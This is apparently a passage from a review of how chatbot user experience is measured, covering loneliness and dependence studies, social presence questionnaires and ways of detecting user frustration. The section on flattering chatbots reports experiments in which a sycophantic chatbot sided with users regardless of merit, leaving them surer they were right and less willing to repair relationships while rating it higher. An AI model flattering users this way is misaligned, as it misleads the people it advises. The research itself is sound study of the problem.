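Effects on a person's life are even harder to see from a rating after one chat. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

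On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year or other outside events could explain both changes. At average levels of use, people in the voice groups ended the study less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users. People who talked about personal topics ended the study slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

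Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text, but longer use does not necessarily mean greater satisfaction. Across the study, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. The effects were small, and the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so some may have chatted more because their lives were getting worse.

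Favourable opinions of the chatbot didn't always go with better outcomes either. People who trusted it more at the end of the study tended to be more dependent on it, and those who saw it as a friend socialised less with other people. But people who felt that it was concerned about their feelings socialised more. Fang and colleagues treat these relationships as ideas to test in later experiments, since people formed their opinions during the same weeks that their habits changed.

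#### Flattering chatbots

Experiments on flattery give clearer evidence, because researchers decide which users receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version, which sides with the user regardless of the merits, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

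The extra certainty came from the chatbot's behaviour and not from the facts of the conflict, because random assignment should have spread any people who were in the right evenly between the groups. Agreement would have served those people well, and some relationships may not be worth repairing, so not every user was necessarily worse off. But a chatbot that makes people surer of themselves whatever they have done gives poor advice to at least some of them, and higher quality ratings would reward its developers for that advice.

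Users may report a problem with a chatbot on a questionnaire and still be influenced by it just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that warnings changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot serves its users also need to measure outcomes, for example by checking whether its answer was correct or by asking a user six months later whether her phone contract suits her.

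## Social presence: the sense of being with someone

Two chatbots can give the woman choosing a phone contract the same advice and still feel different to use. She may feel that she is talking to someone if the chatbot greets her by name and sympathises about her cracked screen, and that she is filling in a form if it doesn't. Researchers measure this difference as social presence, a term they first used for telephones and letters. That history still affects how they word their questions.

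### From the medium to the user

In 1976 the psychologists John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie tried to explain why people can settle some matters by telephone or letter but prefer to meet for others. They defined social presence as how much the other person, and so the relationship, stands out in an exchange. A telephone call carries tone of voice but no facial expressions, and a letter carries neither, so a letter has less social presence. They regarded social presence as a "quality of the medium itself" (quoted in Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018, *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*). On a strict reading, an affectionate text chatbot and a curt one would have the same social presence, because both use text.

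In the 1990s, the communication researcher Joseph Walther argued that people adapt to a medium, and that two people who only write to each other can become as close as people who meet, though it takes longer. Oh and colleagues point out that the medium still matters, especially when people have little time. Most chatbot experiments last only a few minutes, so the medium may matter more in them than for someone who has used a chatbot for a year.

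Later definitions treat social presence as something the user experiences. *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence* (Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, 2003) defines it as the "sense of being with another". *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence* (Harms and Biocca, 2004) also requires awareness of the other, attention, understanding of what the other says and feels, and some influence on each other. It refers to "a perceived entity", which could include software. Under these definitions, two people can use the same chatbot and experience different amounts of social presence.

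### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in something that isn't human, often accompanies social presence. But a shopper can find a mannequin lifelike without feeling that she has company, and people can feel that a dog is good company without thinking it seems human. In one experiment reviewed by Oh and colleagues, people reported more social presence with a partner whose picture looked only slightly human than with one whose picture looked very human or who had no picture.

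Believing that a partner is conscious goes beyond sensing its presence, but some questionnaires, including the Godspeed questionnaire for robots, count this belief as part of anthropomorphism. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people rate the companion chatbot Replika on scales from "Machinelike" to "Humanlike", "Not conscious" to "Conscious", and "Dead" to "Alive". A person who finds Replika's conversation very human but is sure that it has no inner life would give it a middling score. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measures the two separately, with some items on whether an AI companion can feel hungry or embarrassed and others on whether users felt that it knew they were paying attention to it.

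Co-presence is the sense of sharing a place with someone, but researchers use the word inconsistently. Oh and colleagues treat it as another name for social presence, while Harms and Biocca make it one of six parts of social presence. *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) scores the two separately, defining co-presence as a feeling of being physically together and social presence as a feeling of psychological connection. Comparing two "co-presence" scores therefore requires checking the questionnaire items.

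Rapport, the feeling of getting on well with someone, is different from social presence. People can sense the presence of a stranger in a lift without feeling any rapport. *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) nevertheless scores social presence as one part of a rapport questionnaire, along with the quality of the interaction and how much people liked the agent.

These distinctions do not always appear in people's answers. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of chatbots as emotional support, started with separate groups of items on anthropomorphism and empathy, including "I sometimes feel like I'm talking to a person, not a program". A factor analysis merged the groups into one factor, which the paper calls humanlikeness. This may be because users who find a chatbot warm also tend to find it human and understanding.

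#### Three cases

Someone who types her worries into a chatbot, knowing that it is software, may feel that something is listening to her. This is social presence, and she can experience it without thinking that the chatbot is conscious or in the room with her. According to *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025), people typically think artificial agents can choose, recognise and remember but not feel, and still report a sense of being with another.

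A customer who mistakes a human support worker for a bot may experience little social presence, even though the worker is conscious and paying attention. Researchers sometimes create this situation on purpose. In some versions of a well-known stress test, participants perform a task in front of a committee of virtual characters and believe they are alone with software, while experimenters listen from another room and secretly control the characters. If these participants report little social presence, they are describing their experience correctly, although they are wrong to believe that no person is involved.

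Researchers more often tell participants that software is a person than that a person is software. Of 20 studies in one meta-analysis that compared reactions to people and to software, 19 misled participants, typically by telling some of them that a person was controlling a character that was really software. Participants reported more social presence when they thought a person was in control, but they behaved no differently. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* suggests that some participants may have seen through the story and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

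The third case is a voice agent in a headset, which Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) tested in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*. Twenty-four people each held four three-minute conversations with the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some conversations, the voice seemed to come from a particular spot in the room and to move around. In some, the listener also heard the agent walking, typing, pouring water or handling toy blocks. Both additions increased co-presence, the feeling that the agent was there with them, but the sounds also reduced another part of social presence by making the agent seem less attentive. One participant felt "in the same room as the agent" but thought it was trying to multitask.

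### Word pairs and warmth

Short, Williams and Christie measured social presence by asking people to rate a medium between pairs of opposite words, usually on a seven-point scale. The best-known pairs are unsociable–sociable, insensitive–sensitive, cold–warm and impersonal–personal. These words suit a comparison between letters and telephone calls, but they describe manner, so a rude chatbot could give users a strong sense of being with someone and still score low on social presence.

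A later questionnaire, the Temple Presence Inventory, avoids some of this confusion. *FVA* (2019) used it to evaluate virtual characters and scored social presence separately from "social richness", which covers words such as sociable, warm and sensitive.

David Gefen and Detmar Straub wrote their social presence items for email in the 1990s and then adapted them for online shops. In *Consumer trust in B2C e-Commerce and the importance of social presence*, they reasoned that people normally learn to trust others by dealing with them, which a shop's website doesn't allow. They thought a website that gave some sense of human contact might make up for this. *Exploring the effects of a non-interactive talking avatar on social presence* uses five such items for a website. The first is "There is a sense of human contact in the website", and the others replace "human contact" with "personalness",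 "sociability", "human warmth" or "human sensitivity".

An online shop can raise its social presence ratings without giving customers anyone to talk to. *Manipulating Social Presence Through the Web Interface* (2004) varied social presence by changing the text and pictures on a shopping site. The questionnaire items therefore measure how human a system seems, which is closer to warmth than to the sense of being with someone.

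Chatbot researchers can reuse the items with almost no changes. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), participants rated statements such as "When I talked to Agent Blue I felt a sense of sociability". This wording lets participants answer without deciding what Agent Blue thinks or feels.

### The Networked Minds inventory

The Networked Minds inventory asks about the partner directly. *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory* (Biocca and Harms, 2003) presents it as suitable for studies of interaction with other people or with artificially intelligent agents. The 2004 version has 36 items, six for each part of social presence. Half of the items are about the respondent and the other half are matching items about the partner, as the table shows.

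| Subscale | Sample item about the partner | Alpha | What a high score might mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | (My partner) noticed me | .84 | It responded to what the user typed |
| Attentional allocation | (My partner) remained focused on me throughout our interaction | .81 | It kept to the topic and remembered earlier messages |
| Message understanding | (My partner) found it easy to understand me | .87 | Its replies were relevant |
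| Affective understanding | (My partner) could tell how I felt | .86 | Its wording suited the user's mood |
| Affective interdependence | (My partner) was sometimes influenced by my moods | .85 | Its tone changed with the user's |
| Behavioural interdependence | The behavior of (my partner) was often in direct response to my behavior | .82 | It replied to messages, as every working chatbot does |

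The co-presence items in this version ask whether each partner noticed the other and, despite the subscale's name, don't mention a place. The 2003 version does cover the feeling of being together in the same space, according to *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), so the two versions can give different co-presence scores for the same chat.

To test the inventory, Harms and Biocca asked 240 students to spend five minutes getting to know another student, who was really working for the researchers. They met in person, by video call or on AOL Instant Messenger, a text chat service. The researchers deleted 64 of the original 100 items, mostly because they were unreliable, confusing or poorly matched with the paired item that swapped the two people's roles. The remaining 36 items fitted six factors. But the researchers used the same answers to choose the items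 and test the factors, so they still needed to confirm the structure with a new group of people.

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to which subscale. The averages in the comparison tables match those in the list of items only if three labels are rearranged. With the labels corrected, the students who met in person scored higher than the others on co-presence (5.11 against 4.51 out of 7), attention (4.93 against 4.44), message understanding (5.08 against 4.62) and affective understanding (4.25 against 3.46). The groups did not differ significantly on either kind of interdependence.

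Text scored higher than video on message understanding (4.82 against 4.42) and behavioural interdependence (4.46 against 4.08), and the other four subscales showed no significant difference. This was surprising because video should score higher if social presence depends on how many cues a medium carries. Harms and Biocca concluded that either the inventory was not sensitive enough or the theory was wrong. Familiarity with the text service may also explain the result, because over 95% of the students had used it before and most had never used the video program. If so, some subscales partly measure how smoothly the conversation went.

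*Prompt Your Mind* (Su, Yang and Guo, 2023) used four of the Networked Minds dimensions to compare ChatGPT with a version that suggested questions for the user to ask next. The 24 participants reported better social connection with the version that made suggestions, although both used the same model.

### When the partner may have nothing to share

The inventory assumes a partner with attention and feelings, and a chatbot may have neither. The usual reply is that the scale measures what users perceive. Someone at a puppet show can say how sad the puppet looks without believing that it feels sad. Similarly, a user's report that a chatbot seemed to understand her is useful whether or not the chatbot understood anything.

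The headset experiment supports this reply, because its attention items measured a real change in what people perceived. Cheng and colleagues note that their agent "cannot technically be 'distracted'", but participants still rated its attention lower when they heard it typing or pouring water. In the interviews, 13 of the 24 said it seemed distracted.

The reply works less well when people answer based on what they know about software. In one item, respondents rate how much they agree that their partner was easily distracted from them when other things were going on. A user who knows that chatbots don't get distracted will disagree strongly, which raises her score for social presence even if she had no sense of being with someone. She will also disagree that the chatbot could tell how she felt, which lowers her score.

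The item "(My partner's) emotions were not clear to me" is even more confusing. Someone who thinks the chatbot has no emotions could agree, because she saw none, or disagree, because it was clear that there were none. The researcher would count the first answer as low social presence and the second as high, although both answers reflect the same belief.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to answer based on how the conversation felt, regardless of what they know about the technology. They can also score items about the user separately from items about the agent, as Cheng and colleagues did. In that study, the activity sounds clearly raised co-presence on the items about the user, but the change on the items about the agent fell just short of significance.

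Questionnaires need separate items for whether users believe their partner is controlled by a human or a computer. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) measured co-presence and attention with Networked Minds items, and used three other items to measure whether a virtual interviewee's behaviour had felt human-controlled or computer-controlled. With both measures, researchers can check whether people who felt they were with someone also thought that a person was there.

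### Emma and XRO23

A study of banking chatbots shows how easily a scale can measure something other than what its name suggests. Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust*, asked 410 people in the UK to read a description of one of two imaginary chatbots. Both came from a trusted bank, kept data safe and worked out how much the customer could afford to save. One was called XRO23, and the other was called Emma and was polite, used the customer's preferred name, understood feelings and said things like "You're doing great, carry on".

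Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 7. Following an earlier chatbot study, the researchers called the total score "social presence". The table lists shortened versions of the statements.

| Item | What it asks about |
|---|---|
| Would feel a sense of human contact | Social presence |
| There was a sense of human warmth | Warmth |
| Would feel a sense of sociability | Warmth, or social presence |
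| Would feel that someone was "a real source of comfort" | Social support |
| Would feel that someone was there in times of need | Social support |

The first three items resemble Gefen and Straub's. The last two match items in the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support, a 1988 questionnaire about help from family, friends and a "special person", almost word for word. Social support is the belief that someone will help and comfort you, and it can occur with or without social presence, just as presence can occur without support. For example, a sister in another country can be a great comfort without being present.

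The five items had an alpha of .93, which implies an average correlation of about .73 by the formula in the first section. People who expected warmth from the chatbot also tended to expect comfort, but this doesn't show that warmth and comfort are the same thing. The experiment itself also raised the correlations, because half of the participants read about a chatbot that was friendly in every way and the other half about one that was not.

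The median total was 16 for Emma and 10 for XRO23. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen reader of the Emma description would score higher than a reader of the XRO23 description about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, which is a moderate difference. But totals could range from 5 to 35, and answering every item neutrally would give 20, so the typical reader of the Emma description still leaned towards disagreeing that she would provide human contact, warmth or comfort. Emma seemed less lifeless than XRO23, but the scores don't show that she gave people a sense of company.

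The support items also make the cause of the difference unclear. Readers may have rated Emma higher on comfort simply because they had read that she encouraged people and responded to their feelings. If most of the difference came from the two support items, the study found that people expect support after reading a supportive description. Ng and colleagues did not publish results for each item, but they could settle the question by averaging the first three items and the last two separately.

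Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, so the answers are predictions of what talking to one would be like. People who gave higher social presence ratings also tended to trust the chatbot more, but participants did not trust Emma more than XRO23 and were less willing to give Emma their account number, sort code and payment details.

### What changes the scores

Later experiments have let people talk to working systems, although many still change several things at once. Lim and colleagues gave 60 people a GPT-4 health coach. Forty wore a virtual reality headset and spoke to a human-looking coach in a living room, and the other 20 typed to a coach with no body. The virtual coach scored higher on every kind of presence, but the size of the difference varied widely between kinds.

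| Study | People | What changed | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | 410 | Name, politeness and emotional language in a written description | Higher "social presence" total (median 16 against 10) | *r* = .30 |
| Lim and colleagues | 60 | Headset, body, voice and room instead of text chat | Higher social presence (3.16 against 2.81 out of 5) | *d* = 0.6 |
| Lim and colleagues | 60 | The same | Higher co-presence (3.49 against 2.58) | *d* = 1.2 |
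| Cheng and colleagues | 24 | Voice located in the room | Higher co-presence, no overall change in attention | .16 for co-presence |
| Cheng and colleagues | 24 | Sounds of the agent's activities | Higher co-presence, lower attention, lower message understanding | .16, .23 and .11 |

The effect sizes for the first two studies are calculated from their published statistics. The *r* is the test statistic *z* divided by the square root of the sample size, and by convention about .3 is medium. The figures for the headset study are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a feature explains after excluding variation due to the other features. By convention, .06 is medium and .14 is large. The three kinds of effect size are on different scales, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

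In the study by Lim and colleagues, the gap between the seated coach and the text version was about twice as large for co-presence as for social presence. Putting a coach in a chair opposite users makes it seem to share a room with them, but it adds less to their sense of psychological connection. A study that measured only co-presence would have exaggerated how much closer people felt to the coach. The difference in social presence is uncertain, because only 20 people used the text version and the scale's alpha was a modest .71.

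Voice alone often raises social presence, but not always. Of the six comparisons of text with audio in the review by Oh and colleagues, four found more social presence with audio, one found no difference, and one found less in some circumstances. According to *Disclosure By Design* (2026), listeners automatically treat intonation, accent and emotion in a voice as signs of who is speaking and what they want. Synthetic speech therefore seems more like a person than text does, even to people who know that it is artificial. This helps explain why Short, Williams and Christie's theory still partly holds, although it makes no predictions about a chatbot's choice of words.

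The effects of names and emotional language are harder to judge because researchers often vary them together, as in the Emma study. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) independently varies the chatbot's identity (the name "Jamie" and a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002" and a robot picture), how much emotion it expresses, and whether it uses emojis, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. Adding a social presence scale to this design would show whether a name matters when the emotional language is the same.

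Increasing social presence may also have little effect on other outcomes. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), people who used more sophisticated chatbots felt more social presence, which was linked to stronger commitment to their goals. But the estimated effect on commitment through social presence was only 0.02 for each step up in sophistication. It is also uncertain whether social presence caused this increase, because the researchers could assign people to a chatbot but not to a level of social presence.

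### Is there a validated scale for today's chatbots?

No social presence scale appears to have been fully validated for chatbots that run on large language models. The closest candidates come from neighbouring fields. *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a scale for robots, and *Exploring the Reliability and Validity of the PSCP Social Presence Scale* (Özek and Fer, 2026) tests one on students learning English. The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire was written for artificial agents in general and measures 19 qualities, including social presence. *Enhancing Supermarket Robot Interaction* (2024) found the questionnaire's full 90-question version impractical for testing a robot that used language models.

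Studies of language-model chatbots therefore mostly borrow scales designed for other technologies. For example, *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024) measured social presence with a virtual character using five items from the Multimodal Presence Scale, which was written for virtual reality.

A proper validation would need several hundred people to talk to real chatbots and rate social presence, warmth, anthropomorphism and social support in the same session. Researchers could then see whether the social presence items form a separate factor. They could also include a chatbot that is friendly but ignores what users say, and one that is blunt but follows every detail. If the scale measures the sense of an attentive partner rather than warmth, the blunt chatbot should score higher.

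## Frustration, and why it has no standard chatbot scale

A chatbot can be good company and still frustrate users by failing to do what they asked. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz's definition of frustration as the state that arises when an obstacle stops someone from satisfying a need. *Frustration* (Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2023) applies the idea to computers, which frustrate people by unexpectedly delaying or thwarting their goals. Both definitions require a goal and an obstacle as well as a bad feeling, but most questionnaires measure only the feeling.

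### Frustration and its neighbours

The woman choosing a phone contract might have to tell the chatbot three times how much data she needs because it keeps misreading the number. On the fourth attempt it finds a contract that costs less than she expected, and she leaves satisfied despite the frustration. A chat can also leave her dissatisfied without frustrating her, for example when the chatbot promptly finds her a mediocre contract.

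Users can be annoyed even when nothing is blocking their goals. For example, a chatbot that praises every question may irritate a user who is getting everything he asks for. Mental effort also differs from frustration. A student who asks a chatbot for hints on a proof may think hard for an hour and enjoy it, while someone who types "agent" six times to reach a human is frustrated but hardly thinking.

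Anger usually involves blaming someone, and people can feel it when nothing has gone wrong. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as eat an unhealthy meal, and a chatbot tried to dissuade them. Participants sent ready-made messages, so the chatbot had little chance to misunderstand them. A blunt chatbot that told them what not to do made them angrier than a polite one, but participants described the polite one as boring. Neither reaction came from an obstacle, unless being told what to do counts as one.

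People's frustration with language models seems to depend mostly on whether the models do their job. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a model's competence and warmth. Frustration ratings were 2.16 points lower with maximal than with minimal competence, but only 0.74 points lower with maximal than with minimal warmth. Medium competence already lowered them by 1.95 points, which fits the idea that frustration comes from failure, although ratings may also have had little room to fall further. The effect of warmth is harder to explain by blocked goals alone. A warm manner may make failure easier to bear, or people may use the rating to express general dislike.

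### Borrowed questions and what else they measure

Many researchers borrow the frustration question from the NASA Task Load Index, which NASA developed in the 1980s to measure workload in flight simulators and laboratory tasks. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a line divided into 20 steps. For frustration, they rate how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" they felt, as opposed to "secure, gratified, content, relaxed and complacent".

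The frustration question in NASA's Task Load Index covers several feelings, including insecurity and stress. A patient describing chest pain to a health chatbot may feel both, however well the chatbot works. An earlier version of the index had separate scales for stress and frustration, but NASA's researchers found them redundant. This is plausible for pilots, whose stress and frustration both come from the task, but in a chat the stress may come from the subject of the conversation.

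The overall workload score can also hide frustration, because it is a weighted average of six factors. Each person compares the factors in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose a user rates frustration 90 out of 100 and the other five factors 20. If she picks frustration in all five of its comparisons, her score is (5 × 90 + 10 × 20) / 15, or about 43. If she never picks it, her score is 20. Researchers interested in frustration therefore need to report its rating separately.

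The closest thing to a frustration scale for conversation is the annoyance subscale of SASSI, a questionnaire for speech recognition systems. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, wrote 50 statements and analysed 214 completed questionnaires about eight systems, including voice dialling, car controls and telephone banking. They found six factors and named one of them annoyance. Its five items describe the interaction as repetitive, boring, irritating and frustrating, and the system as too inflexible. The subscale's alpha was .77, which implies an average correlation of about .40 between items.

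The annoyance subscale measures tedium more than frustration. Its factor explained 57% of the variation in answers to "repetitive" but only 26% for "frustrating" (the squared loadings). A bored user who was never blocked could score higher than a user whom the system blocked. For example, if the bored user rates the five items 6, 6, 3, 2 and 3 out of 7 and the blocked user rates them 2, 1, 5, 7 and 4, their scores are 4.0 and 3.8. The statement closest to describing a blocked goal, that the system didn't always do what the user wanted, belongs to the accuracy factor instead. Hone and Graham also dropped "I sometimes felt angry using the system" because it loaded on more than one factor.

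The User Engagement Scale measures frustration as a lack of usability. Its usability subscale covers negative feelings, control and effort, according to *A practical approach to measuring user engagement* (O'Brien, Cairns and Hall, 2018), which shortened the scale from 31 items to 12, with three in each of four subscales. The three usability items are about finding the system frustrating, confusing and taxing. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of mental health chatbots with 180 participants, reworded the frustration item as "I felt frustrated while using the chatbot". When O'Brien and colleagues tested the short form on 344 people who had searched for books online, the usability subscale had the lowest reliability of the four (omega .70).

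The Usability Metric for User Experience (UMUX), a four-item questionnaire from 2010, includes the statement "Using this system is a frustrating experience". But many researchers now use UMUX-LITE, described in the section on satisfaction, which keeps only the items on requirements and ease of use. *A Comparison of SUS, UMUX-LITE, and UEQ-S* shows that the shorter version drops the frustration item and another about spending too much time correcting things, which comes close to describing a blocked goal.

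General mood scales are even less suitable. In the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, published in 1988, people rate how strongly they feel each of 20 emotions from 1 to 5. The ten negative words include "irritable", "upset" and "hostile", but also "scared", "guilty" and "ashamed", and "frustrated" is not among them. A very frustrated user might give 4 for irritable, 3 for upset and 1 for the other eight, which adds up to a negative mood score of 15, close to the minimum of 10.

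| Measure | Share of the score that comes from the frustration question | What could raise the score without a blocked goal |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | Between none and a third of the weights | Anxiety about the task, hard thinking |
| SASSI annoyance subscale | One item in five | Boredom, repetition |
| User Engagement Scale, short form | One item in three of the usability subscale, one in twelve overall | Confusion, effort |
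| UMUX | One item in four | Poor fit with the user's requirements |
| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule | None | Any bad mood, whatever its cause |

For the User Engagement Scale and UMUX, the last column refers to scores in the unfavourable direction, since researchers normally reverse the frustration item so that a high total is good.

### Diaries of frustration

Diary studies collect much more information about each episode. For the 2004 paper *Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration*, Irina Ceaparu, Jonathan Lazar, Katie Bessière and colleagues asked 111 computer users to log their frustrating experiences, including what had gone wrong and how much time they had lost. They estimated that people lost between a third and a half of their computer time. Common causes of frustration were error messages, dropped connections and slow downloads. In later work, Bessière and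 others separately measured frustration with a single incident, frustration over a whole session and mood afterwards.

More recent studies found smaller losses. In Hertzum (2010), an earlier paper also called *Frustration*, 21 people spent 16% of their computer time trying to fix problems. In the study by Hertzum and Hornbæk, 234 online participants lost between 11% and 20% of an hour on average, or about 7 to 12 minutes.

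The figures depend on people's own estimates, and people watching for frustration probably notice more of it. But a diary links each feeling to an event, which none of the questionnaires above does. The method would work for chatbots with few changes, because a user could log the failed request, what the chatbot did instead and how long it took to recover.

### Why nobody has written a chatbot version

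No questionnaire designed specifically to measure frustration with chatbots appears to exist as of late 2026. One reason is that in general scales, frustration counts as the low end of something else, usually usability or satisfaction, so a frustration item looks redundant when researchers shorten a scale. The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire and the BUS-11 both cover misunderstandings or poor answers, but neither has an item about feeling frustrated, so researchers have to guess how much these problems bothered users.

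SASSI could have filled the gap, but its authors never finished developing it. Fourteen years after the original paper, Hone (2014) wrote in *Usability measurement for speech systems* that only the first stage was complete. She called for collaborators to collect at least 300 more questionnaires and to have people rate the same system again after about two months. She also judged that the main independent test of SASSI had too few participants for factor analysis.

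Frustration is also poorly suited to the usual way of building scales, because factor analysis needs answers that vary from person to person. If a chatbot works for most participants, most will rate every frustration item near the bottom, and the few who got stuck will supply nearly all the variation. To get more varied answers, researchers would have to deliberately build chatbots that fail at different moments and with different severity.

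Companies that run chatbots want to know that a customer is frustrated while they can still repair the conversation or hand it to a human. A questionnaire at the end comes too late for that, so much of the recent research has focused on detecting frustration from transcripts and recordings.

### Signs of frustration in the logs

Frustrated users often rephrase or repeat a request, abandon the conversation or ask for a human, but each of these signs is ambiguous. Someone may hang up because the doorbell rang, and a frustrated customer may stay because she needs the appointment. A user may say "no" to five appointments in a row without being frustrated. Some people want a human before the chatbot has done anything wrong, and Hone and Graham dropped a statement about preferring a human operator because it, too, loaded on more than one factor. O'Brien and colleagues note that time spent on a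 task can also indicate either engagement or frustration.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues therefore relied on human judgement. Three experts from a company whose system books appointments and routes callers marked 555 real conversations with the system as frustrated or not. Their agreement had a kappa of .48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published results imply that about a third of the conversations had a final label of frustrated. With that proportion, a kappa of .48 means that any two experts agreed on roughly 77% of conversations, compared with about 56% expected by chance.

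The researchers then tested automatic methods against the final labels. In the table, recall is the share of frustrated conversations that a method found, and precision is the share of conversations it flagged that were labelled frustrated.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults, swear words and negative words | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 58% | 51% |
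| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 92% | 34% |
| Classifier using signs of dialogue breakdown | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with two examples | 96% | 75% |

The company was already using the word list, which must have found only one or two of the frustrated conversations. Most frustrated users don't swear. In one conversation, a user explained, without negative language, that they couldn't do any time before 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offered the next free slot anyway. The sentiment model did no better than chance on whole conversations, partly because it counted the system's own apologies as negative sentiment. Its precision was 34%, which random alarms would also achieve when a third of conversations are frustrated.

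The two language models did much better, mainly because they could use the whole conversation. Their scores were clearly worse when they saw only the last message. Llama agreed with the final labels on about 88% of conversations. By the same arithmetic as above, each expert agreed with the majority of the three about as often, so Llama was probably close to the limit that these labels allow. Newer models may be better at reading conversations, but that would be hard to show with labels on which experts disagree this much.

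A transcript also leaves out the voice. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients, in which about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Patients in two calls answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and annotators who listened to the recordings heard frustration in only one of the answers. On a balanced set of 150 turns, kappas for agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from .67 to .78.

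Across 30 calls, the annotators marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five AI models that read the transcripts found only 3 or 4 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 when it was given the recordings and told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but only 4 when it was given the recordings with the same instructions as for the transcripts. The models received each turn by itself, whereas the annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation, so missing context may explain part of the difference. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) found a similar result with synthetic speech. None of the eight voice models it tested reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words expressed it too. A log search for frustration is therefore likely to miss quiet users who answer briefly.

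### How well ratings and logs agree

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between users' own frustration ratings at the end of a chat and moment-by-moment evidence from the same chat. The figures above measure how well machines agree with experts and experts with one another, but the experts could be wrong about what users felt, particularly when users hid it.

In their study of eye patients, Michael and colleagues looked for calls likely to contain frustration, partly by choosing patients who had given low satisfaction ratings. In the 24 calls that one annotator labelled from start to finish, only 65 of 564 turns (11.5%) were frustrated. This suggests that a patient can give a low rating after a call in which most turns showed no frustration. But the researchers also chose calls in which patients said they didn't want to talk to an automated clinician, so the ratings and the turn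 labels were not independent evidence.

NASA's evidence about memory is more encouraging. In a helicopter simulation and another simulated control task, ratings that people gave afterwards correlated highly with those they had given during the task. However, they made the later ratings while watching a replay that paused after each segment, whereas chatbot users usually rate the whole session at once from memory. Researchers could easily copy the NASA procedure by showing people their own transcript and asking them to rate each part.

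### What a final rating loses

A single rating at the end of a chat has to summarize the user's frustration throughout. The table shows how frustrated a user might be, from 0 to 100, at two-minute intervals in three ten-minute chats about a phone contract.

| What happens | Minute 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misreads the data allowance, then recovers | 10 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
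| Chatbot is slow throughout | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Chatbot finds a contract but can't place the order | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

The average is 40 in all three chats, so a user who remembered every moment perfectly and averaged them would rate the chats the same. People don't usually average this way. Psychologists have found that when people rate an unpleasant experience afterwards, the rating tends to follow its worst moment and its ending. If users averaged those two values, the three chats would score 50, 40 and 90. The failed order would then stand out, but the misread allowance would look only slightly worse than the slow chatbot, although its peak of 90 was more than twice as high. A researcher could not recover that peak from the score of 50 alone.

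Researchers also can't tell from the rating what caused the frustration. A rating of 50 could come from a misunderstanding, a slow reply, a refusal or the user's own poor phone signal, and each needs a different fix. The user may not be rating the chatbot at all, since she may be frustrated that no contract fits her budget.

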